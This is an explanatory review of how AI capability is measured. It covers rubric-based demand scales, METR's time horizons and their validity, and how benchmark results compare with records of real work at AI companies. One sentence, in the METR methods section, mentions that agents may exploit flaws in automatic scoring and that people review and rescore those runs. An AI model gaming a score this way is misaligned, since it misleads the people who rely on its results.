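GPT-4o may rate a question's demands less accurately if it cannot answer the question. To check this, Zhou and colleagues correlated GPT-4o's failures with the difference between its ratings and the human consensus. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, which they take as evidence that the two are mostly unrelated. But the correlations for knowledge of applied, natural and social science were 0.38, 0.27 and 0.29, so on these scales GPT-4o's ratings tended to differ more from the consensus on questions it got wrong. These estimates are rough because each scale had 50 questions, and several other scales had negative correlations.

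Human consensus is also an unreliable standard for the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues report that raters sometimes disagreed because of gaps in their own knowledge. In a separate check, a researcher reviewed 50 questions that GPT-4o had flagged as having a wrong official answer. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell for the remaining 62%.

GPT-4o also makes clear mistakes when rating easy questions. It rated the applied science demand of a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation at level 4, while the human raters put it at 0. The question requires knowledge of natural science instead.

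### The spacing and the top of the scales

No one has tested whether one person in 1,000 can solve a level-4 question. Zhou and colleagues leave that calibration to future work, but they already treat the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. Their rule of thumb does not support this, because doubling the level does not make solvers rarer by a fixed factor. People who can solve a question become ten times rarer from level 1 to level 2 and a hundred times rarer from level 2 to level 4.

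Uneven spacing would make it misleading to call a model equally good at logic and chemistry because its ability in each is 4.3. The spacing would hardly affect the forests' predictions, because a decision tree only uses whether a rating is above or below a cut-off. Stretching part of the scale moves the cut-off but leaves the same questions on each side.

The top of the scale is a more serious problem because Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still solved many of them. To complete the curves, they assumed that every model's success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumed point half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation that depends on this assumption. Harder questions can extend the scale without changing the old ratings, but somebody has to write them and rate them reliably.

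### What existing benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues also used demand levels to examine construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the property it is named after. They applied two criteria. A benchmark should include a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to measure, with a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. Its mean demand on every unrelated ability should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

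For example, the questions in a test of medical calculation varied enough only in how much searching through text they required. Those in a logical reasoning test from a civil service examination varied more in their demands for knowledge of applied and social science. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but a benchmark whose questions all make similar demands on an ability cannot be used to find the level of demand at which a model starts to fail.

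Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the work as resolving the debate about whether AI can reason, because tests that seem to conflict demand different levels of the same abilities. This explains why one model can score 90.5% on one reasoning test and 13.3% on another. The curves are based only on whether the model's answers were right, so they don't show how it reached them.

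### Scales set by expert judgement

ADeLe rates tasks and then measures models on them. Other scales describe levels of capability in words, and experts decide which level current systems have reached.

An early example is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing systems' performance with people's. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. It places ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging", defined as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. It does not supply a test, so two experts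 could apply the same definitions and disagree about a system's level.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a more detailed set of AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after working with more than 50 experts. The indicators have five levels in each of nine domains, with level 5 representing the full range of human ability. In the first edition, the OECD rated the best systems as of November 2024 at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rated them at level 2 for problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

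Unlike ADeLe, these indicators cover robots and physical skills, and a policymaker can read them without knowing any benchmarks. But the ratings describe systems as of November 2024. Since then, the best models have gone from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest problems to almost all of them. One mathematics benchmark cannot determine a level for problem solving in general, but after such a change the problem-solving rating is not a reliable guide to current systems.

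### Capability profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to keep expert judgements valid for longer by asking experts about their work instead of about AI. Employees may be poor at predicting what an unfamiliar system can do, but they know what their own jobs require, and those requirements change more slowly than AI systems do.

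Prunty and colleagues follow ADeLe in rating benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, but their scales are different and cover memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. They chose abilities that employers can take for granted in nearly every adult, because an AI system may lack them. They used the ratings to estimate the capabilities of six AI systems. Separately, 410 employees in six occupational fields judged how important each capability was for their work activities. Combining the estimates with these judgements gives a score for how well a system suits an activity, a job or a whole organisation.

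The systems' capabilities varied more between scales than between model families. The work activities relied on much the same core capabilities, so the scores may not distinguish very sharply between the activities a system can take over and those it can't.

The employees also rated how much each ability matters to their job, not how much of it the job requires. If a job depends mainly on working memory, a system at level 4 on that scale will score well even if the job's hardest cases require level 5. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to choose which applications to pilot first. Rating real work tasks with the rubrics would avoid the problem, but they consider it impractical for most jobs, because employees would have to rate a great many tasks and few suitable collections of tasks exist for a language model to rate.

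They tested whether the method could recover capabilities they had set themselves in simulated systems. This test can show whether the method estimates capabilities accurately, but not whether a system with a high suitability score will do the job well.

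## Difficulty measured in human working time

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures task difficulty in hours of human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model's chance of success falls to 50%, which is called the model's 50% time horizon. By contrast, levels on a rubric have no unit, and the ability scales that analysts fit to many models' results have no natural zero.

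### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people need for a task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each result. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

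The model then attempts the tasks as an agent, using software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. METR tunes this software on a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Human reviewers check runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. If $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task with human time $t$, the curve is

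$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the slope $\beta$. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Tasks in a family of similar tasks count for less, so a family of nine has the same total weight as three unrelated tasks.

At the 50% horizon, $h_{50}$, the log-odds are zero. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ follows from the slope:

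$$h_q = h_{50}\cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% success rate, the odds are 4 to 1, and $\ln 4$ is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth as long, or 24 minutes. The same curve predicts 65% success on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. These horizons imply a slope of about 0.56.

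### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task, so a two-hour horizon does not cover every two-hour task. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar growth but very different horizons. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

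The people METR times are also new to each task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a freelancer or new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less. METR requires a task to be a single piece of work that cannot easily be divided. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

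The 50% is an average over tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task may be far from even. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people widely share METR's chart of horizons against release dates, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are limited in subject and context, and they also have clear instructions and checkable results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

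### From the first results to the 16-hour limit

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported the first results. Across about 170 tasks, the time a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR explained that agents more often failed to string many actions together than lacked the knowledge for a single step. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted this growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

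Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. Over the next nine months horizons grew about sixfold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached an estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa warned readers to take that range seriously, since he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

At the end of January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. It included more long tasks and dropped some flawed ones from the old suite. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals. More importantly, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

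The larger suite also soon approached saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it stated that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. A model's 50% point could by then lie beyond the longest tasks, where there are no results to constrain the curve.

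### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite now includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The update includes a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not arrived. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, two more doublings would bring the horizon close to the 167 hours that the original trend projected for 2030. At the current rate,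 that would take seven or eight months.

The human times behind these figures are less reliable than before, because most of the times in the new suite are estimates. Timing several professionals on a week-long task is expensive, and some will not finish. If the estimates are all twice as long as they should be, the horizon is really 20 hours instead of 40, but the doubling time is unaffected. If the overestimate is proportionally larger for longer tasks, growth will look faster than it is. For example, if a tenfold increase in estimated time corresponds to only a 6.3-fold increase in real time, a doubling every 3.6 months is really a doubling every 4.5 months.

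Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and performed worse than people. Models probably do worse on such tasks because developers improve them by reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply when no program can tell good work from bad.

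Models improved on evaluation design. METR rated designs by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than real usefulness. It is therefore clearer that models improved than how good they became. The suite also has too few tasks of this kind to give a growth rate that could be compared with the one for software.

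### Whether equal steps in time are equal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The baseline was a version of METR's curve in which all systems have the same slope $\beta$. It had already predicted held-out results better than METR's usual method, which gives each system its own slope.

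Their simpler model replaces $\log_2 t$ with a function of it:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and the data determine its shape, except that it may never fall as time increases. Kwa had recommended splines but thought METR had too few tasks to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian got round the shortage by using one curve for all 26 systems.

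The other model, based on item response theory, also lets tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty. Task $i$, with human time $T_i$, has the difficulty

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi_{F(i)}$ is a deviation shared by all tasks in its family and $\varepsilon_i$ is the task's own deviation. The model also allows for repeated runs that tend to agree. If runs were independent given the human time, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so six runs contain much less information than six separate tasks would.

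The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks in the suite were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Under METR's assumption, with a slope of 0.6, success should fall from about 76% to 24% over that interval. If the curve is flat, a system that completes half of the two-minute tasks also completes nearly half of the half-hour tasks, and a small gain in ability moves its 50% horizon from one end of the interval to the other. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

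To test whether the new curves could predict results they had not been fitted to, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. They compared the curves using four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. One score was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and a result of 0 or 1. Another tested the horizon directly by penalising failures on tasks shorter than a system's horizon and successes on longer ones.

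Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The three methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the correction mainly changes the estimates for systems from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since none of the methods uses release dates to estimate the horizons.

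They also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ without converting them back into human time. They chose the zero and the unit to fit METR's published horizons as closely as possible, and the two series were then almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$). Any two measures that rise steeply over the years will correlate strongly, so the high $R^2$ is weak evidence on its own. The abilities also followed METR's published curve more closely than the same model's time horizons did, which is stronger evidence.

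They explain that a system's ability depends on its results on all 228 tasks, so one flat stretch barely affects it. METR's straight-line formula then converts that ability into minutes as if the flat stretch did not exist. They argue that if the true relation is not a straight line, METR's number is a good measure of ability but should not be called a time horizon.

### Five questions about validity

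Expressing ability in minutes is an instance of what Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring, which ties an ability scale to some outside measure of the tasks. Its construct validity depends on five questions, which they would put to any scale of this kind:

1. Are the tasks representative, so that solving them means being capable in the intended sense?
2. Are one ability per system and one difficulty per task enough to describe the results, or would more numbers do significantly better?
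3. Does the outside measure mean the same thing for every task, does it capture what it should, and have the testers measured it well?
4. Does it predict which tasks AI will find difficult?
5. Do equal steps on it correspond to equal steps in difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test the other two. On METR's software tasks, human working time is a strong predictor of difficulty overall but a weak one for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. This is also why equal steps in human time are not comparable in that range.

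Human working time can be a poor predictor of AI success. METR found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to an engineer's hours, and Kwa does not know why it didn't correlate with success.

The third question is hard to answer even for software tasks. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. Where it did have times, it ignored failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either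 direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The paper did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which could change the doubling time as well.

Longer tasks make comparability harder to judge. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond about a day, and another flat stretch there could make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability. The meaning of the unit also becomes less clear, because most projects that take people months require collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job unaided. He concludes that there is no right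 answer, because none of the tasks he describes involves a continuing exchange with a person.

### Few long tasks, and training on tasks like them

A horizon of many hours depends on the few longest tasks in the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Suppose a suite has only ten tasks near a model's limit, and a new model solves six of them where the old one solved four. If those tasks alone decided the result and the slope were 0.6, the new model's horizon would be about 2.5 times as long, even if the two extra successes were luck.

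Cotra, who works at METR, similarly does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the very long tasks are more often guesses.

METR's main reply is that the chart was meant to measure growth. Its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of a factor of two in one horizon hardly changes a trend over many years. For example, Kwa says the slope is almost the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The reply is weaker for claims about recent acceleration, which depend on a few models and the longest tasks. Kwa cites a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

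A separate objection is that models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that can't be marked automatically. Any task that a program can mark can be used for reinforcement learning, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. Kwa largely accepts this objection. He says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

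A wide range of task lengths does not protect against this. If developers have done more of this training each year, it has raised the newest models' horizons the most, and the measured growth rate is too high. METR's choice of tasks could add to the problem. Like most benchmark makers, it mainly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, which could favour the skills that are improving fastest. The open-ended tasks in the November suite partly address this, because they test work that is harder to train for.

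### Horizons at higher reliability

Some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The logistic curve gives a horizon for any success rate. With a two-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. But this estimate depends on the curve being right at its extreme end, where METR has the least evidence.

Even the 80% horizon depends on results at every task length, because it is read from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. Suppose the model in the example improves only on very long tasks. The best-fitting curve becomes less steep, and its slope might fall from 0.6 to 0.5 while the 50% horizon rises from 120 to 132 minutes. The 80% horizon then drops from 24 minutes to 19, although the model has not become worse at anything.

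Kwa estimates that properly measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time. This agrees with the $3/n$ rule, since 300 tasks without a failure are just enough to show a failure rate below about 1%. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in total. Running each one more often would not make up for the shortage, and a suite that lacks variety may leave out the kind of task on which the model would fail.

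The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Most would have to be very short, and METR finds short tasks harder to design and to time reliably.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. But both come from the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement is weak evidence about the horizon at 99% reliability.

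## How the measures compare with records of real work

METR estimates time horizons from tasks chosen for testing and scored by a program. Tasks at work come from a different distribution, and a colleague or customer decides whether the result is good enough. Evidence about the effect of these differences comes from expert reviews of work that a program had already scored, and from companies' records of the tasks their staff give to AI agents.

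### The same work marked twice

METR (2025) gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that could have been added to the project's code without further work.

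The agent's 38% pass rate on automatic tests is close to what the model's time horizon predicts. METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, and a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 then gives 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours. The horizon therefore predicted fairly well how often the agent would pass automatic tests in an unfamiliar project, but not how often its code would be ready to use.

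Only four of the 15 reviewed submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one of these four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. None of the four was ready to merge, but the sample is so small that the true share of test-passing work that is ready to merge could still be as high as 53%.

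METR (2026) ran a larger study with better reviewers. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each submission. The AI-written solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%.

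METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected submissions only had untidy code, but others broke something else or did not fix the problem.

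The adjustment is uncertain because 47 solutions are too few to measure the human approval rate precisely. An agent with an unadjusted rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%, but across the 95% interval for the human rate, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

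METR's study shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of such issues well enough for a project to accept its code. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's researchers work with coding agents. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

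| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These records cover work that somebody wanted done in the company's real code. They support the basic idea behind time horizons, since agents failed more often on longer tasks. But the kind of task mattered at least as much. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. On a curve fitted to the October column, a gap that large would correspond to a roughly 40-fold difference in task length. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, which would explain part of the gap.

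OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure the agents' improvement alone. For example, if agents complete 70% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 6% to 52% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any change in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely in seven months, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

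The bias can also go the other way, because people may give better agents harder tasks. The Next Web reports that requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for tasks of eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold, while active users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. It notes that all these figures come from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in Codex.

A success rate below 50% is compatible with heavy use. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks and checking each result takes half an hour, delegating saves an average of about 53 minutes per task. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran each day for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.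 The survey suggests the researchers find agents valuable, but running time measures activity, not the quality of the results.

### Records from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic publishes the share of all its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Longer tasks get more weight, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks that people chose to delegate, so the two figures do not show which company has the better agents.

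METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this judgement. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It says some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

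### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The gap between benchmark results and these records looks much larger when expressed in task length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared them with internal horizons based on OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

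Naam also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because they compare each company's records with the benchmark scores of the corresponding models.

OpenAI's success rates offer a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. If the tasks in each band cluster around its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the October figures has a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Rounding in the two percentages alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere between 12 and 21 minutes, so Naam's figure is plausible. But the calculation extends the curve far below two hours, where neither band has any tasks. The comparison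 for Google's 9 minutes depends on Naam's reading of the model card.

A ratio of 33 does not mean that agents are 33 times worse at real work. It implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. With a slope of 0.6, we can work out the success rates that this horizon predicts for OpenAI's two bands:

| Estimated human time | Predicted from benchmarks | Half of the prediction | OpenAI's figure |
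|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 89% | 45% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 82% | 41% | 35% |

Agents at OpenAI therefore succeeded about half as often as one would expect from the benchmarks. Because success falls slowly with task length, halving the success rate makes the horizon much shorter. If an agent's success rate were halved at every length, that rate could never exceed 50%, so the agent would have no 80% horizon.

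### What could explain the gap

Stricter judging could produce a gap of about this size, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the work that passed automatic tests. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of results come from different models and different kinds of work. Researchers at OpenAI can also correct an agent and let it continue, but the task would then not count as completed without help.

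Naam himself lists the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. The available tools may not allow what a researcher asks for, or the instructions may contradict each other. If 15% of the tasks in each band were impossible, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on the rest, instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be 77 minutes. Even people may not reach 80% on such work. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had already accepted, so by that standard the people who wrote them would have no 80% horizon either.

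METR and OpenAI may also be measuring hours differently. METR's human times come from people new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the code. If newcomers need four times as long, OpenAI's three-hour tasks would count as 12-hour tasks on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about eight. Ordinary errors in METR's human times would have a smaller effect, since the largest that ErnestScribbler considered moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

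METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. Differences between kinds of task can be as large as the gap Naam found. For example, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated from another index. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon, so a five-point error in the conversion would roughly double or halve his ratios. The 26.7-hour estimate also exceeds 16 hours, the length at which METR considered its older tasks unreliable.

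### Whether real work shows slower progress

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The March and October success rates are more mixed evidence. By the same calculation as before, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, compared with about 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which is less than the uncertainty from rounding.

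Both results come from the same four percentages. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve less steep and limited growth in the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks would have a similar effect, because agents would fail them however much they improved. Naam is therefore right that internal work shows no sign of rapid growth at 80% reliability, but this does not mean that agents have improved slowly on long tasks.

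Records of real work conflict most clearly with test-based measures over finished work, because METR's reviewers and its automatic tests reached different results on the same code. Naam's ratios also reflect a real shortfall in success, but much of their size comes from expressing that shortfall as task length and from using hours that may not be comparable. The two kinds of evidence agree on research judgement. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised their agents' judgement, and METR found the same weakness in its open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. But the interviewees also said that Codex had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. For its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed.
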